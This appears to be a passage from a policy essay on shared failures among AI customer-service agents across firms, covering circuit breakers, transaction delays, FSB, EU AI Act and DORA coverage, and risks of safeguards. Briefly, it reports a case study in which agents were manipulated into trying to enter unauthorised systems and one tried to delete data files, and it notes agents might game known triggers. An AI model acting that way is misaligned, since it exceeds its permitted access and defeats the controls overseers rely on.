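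Such a circuit breaker could work in steps, first slowing the agents, then referring large refund requests to staff and finally pausing all payments. US stock markets already have a similar rule that stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. For shared resources that agents might exhaust, Reid and colleagues want the triggers kept secret so that agents cannot game them. China's experience suggests why secrecy might matter. In January 2016 its regulator suspended a new stock-market circuit breaker that had halted trading twice within a week, after critics said investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

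Secrecy also has a drawback, because firms can't plan staffing around a limit they don't know. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what happens at each step but vary the exact trigger within a known range.

Delays before a transaction becomes final give people time to object. The buyer whose agent spent too much on servers could have cancelled the purchase during a cooling-off period. Card payments already include a delay between the bank's approval and the transfer of money to the shop, and buyers can dispute charges afterwards. Hotels and airlines would have to agree on a similar delay for cancelled rooms and seats.

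Random delays spread out claims better than a fixed delay, because agents that would have arrived together still do if they all wait an hour. In the earlier storm example, the airline can settle 1,500 claims a day. If the 10,000 claims arrive at random times over a week, it receives about 1,430 a day and keeps up. The last traveller waits about as long as she would have in a queue, but agents have less reason to send the same claim twice. The airline would still need a faster route for someone stranded without money for food.

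### What the FSB's work adds

The FSB draft describes two central risks of this subject. AI supply is highly concentrated at several layers, from cloud hosts to models, and reliance on common models can make institutions behave alike. The draft asks each institution to record which AI suppliers it depends on and to plan for losing them. But an institution that does this learns only about its own exposure. Someone else has to combine the records to find out that, for example, 300 banks would lose the same model on the same day.

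The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agents, documentation and suppliers. In one of its case studies, a life insurer found during tests that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

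Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in the final version of its advice, asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret goals in ways that people would not expect. These changes are useful, but they mainly improve control inside each firm.

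The GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, had asked the FSB to stick to general principles and not to turn its practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. This request is reasonable for most of the 12 practices because firms differ. It is less convincing for shared reporting, because a firm that doesn't take part can still benefit from other firms' work.

In a letter to the G20 published in August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about frontier models, the most capable AI models (FSB, 2026). He stressed cyberattacks and asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers were resilient, according to the FSB's summary (FSB, 2026).

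### Do the public rules cover this risk?

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents.

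A cheap model that runs agents for 30,000 shops could fall below that threshold, while a far more powerful model with few users exceeds it. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its impact, and one criterion is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But if an agent supplier with 10,000 clients registers once, it may be counted as a single business user.

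Many of the models behind customer-facing agents probably exceed the threshold anyway, so the larger gap is in which risks their developers have to look for. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists four systemic risks, none of which covers a week of wrong refunds at thousands of firms. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

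The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes much closer. European financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical based on how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, which institutions rely on it and how easily they could replace it. They can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. Authorities can use those registers to look for the hidden chain from a bank to its agent supplier, the model developer and the cloud host.

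The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators then oversee the services that the supplier provides to the financial sector. The FSB draft notes that such oversight can include joint incident exercises with financial institutions.

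Both regimes protect the financial sector. They can cover critical suppliers to banks and payment firms, but airlines and hotel chains do not count as financial institutions. An agent supplier that works mainly for shops and hotels may therefore never come under either regime. Firms outside finance will sometimes benefit indirectly, since a cloud company that fixes a weakness for banks usually fixes it for everyone.

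*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also argues that checking a firm's conduct after the event works poorly when agents act unpredictably and fast, and that regulation should become active instead of reactive. For shared failures, that would mean authorities receiving data while agents are running, which these rules mostly do not provide for.

### Who could close the gaps?

Some gaps need a new law, but a platform or payment network could close others by changing its terms. The table gives the most plausible candidate for each.

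| Remaining gap | Who could close it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can prove their identity at checkout but not in customer service | Payment networks and agent suppliers, through a standards body | Accept one another's credentials for refunds and complaints |
| Firms' logs do not match | Shared customer systems | Require a common case number and signed records |
| Text loses its origin between firms | Shared customer systems and agent suppliers | Preserve a tag on every customer upload |
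| Firms give the same word different meanings | Industry associations | Define the terms that commit money, rooms or seats |
| Nobody tests whole chains of firms | Large agent suppliers, with a public body as referee | Run one exercise on refunds and one on switching models |
| Small shared errors stay hidden | Agent suppliers at first, then a public reporting body | Compare complaints by model version |
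| No limit covers many firms' refunds together | Payment networks | Slow refunds when the total rises abnormally |
| Nobody adds up dependence outside finance | National governments or the EU | Require large suppliers to report client numbers and subcontractors |

Agent suppliers and platforms can start first because they already have the logs and the contracts. They may not want to publish evidence of their own faults, so the reporting body should eventually be a public one. Each supplier can count its own clients, but only governments can require all suppliers to do so.

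### Could the safeguards make matters worse?

A shared registry could become the next single point of failure. If every airline and hotel refuses agents whose identity it can't check, a registry outage locks out every agent. If they accept unchecked agents during an outage, a thief has a reason to cause one. Credentials that work for a while without contacting the registry avoid the worst of this. If each credential lasts 12 hours and agents renew it every six, an outage of less than six hours locks out no agents, but a stolen credential may remain usable for up to 12 hours at firms that don't check whether it has been cancelled. Several registries that recognise one another's credentials would reduce the risk further, provided they don't all use the same cloud host.

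Circuit breakers create a similar danger, because an attacker could file false claims to trigger a pause and block everyone's refunds. That is a good reason to slow payments before stopping them and to keep staff who can release urgent ones by hand.

Customer data needs equal care, since a central store of refund conversations would attract the same kind of thieves as Drift did. Most of the proposed monitoring can work without a central store. Firms can send daily counts of complaints and keep the conversations themselves. For the shared log, they can send fingerprints and disclose the records only in a dispute. But the fingerprint of a short booking reference gives little protection, because six letters or digits have about 2.2 billion possible values and a computer can try them all within minutes. Each fingerprint therefore has to include a random secret that only the firm holds.

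An agent can also prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. Reid and colleagues give the example of proving that an account has enough money without disclosing the balance. Privacy is hardest to protect when the aim is to find people whom several firms have wrongly refused, because someone has to link each person's cases. The traveller with the doctor's letter could link her own cases if her assistant collected the three refusals and she chose to send them to a regulator.

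Small suppliers have reason to worry about cost. If signed logs, tests and reports cost every supplier $200,000 a year, a company with $100 million in sales would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $1 million would spend 20 per cent. Rules that drove out small suppliers would make firms more dependent on the remaining ones, although the rules were supposed to reduce that dependence. The heaviest duties should therefore fall on suppliers whose failure would put the most firms in trouble, and small suppliers should have free software for the basic formats.

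Shared monitoring could weaken competition. A monitor that shows each hotel its rivals' current prices would help their agents keep prices high, and hotels could even learn from refund figures how many claims they can refuse without losing customers. Firms can instead share error types and model versions after a delay, and leave out prices and future plans. Detecting collusion requires current prices, but the sellers should not run that monitor, because they gain from collusion. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also gain from high prices, so a competition authority would be a better choice.
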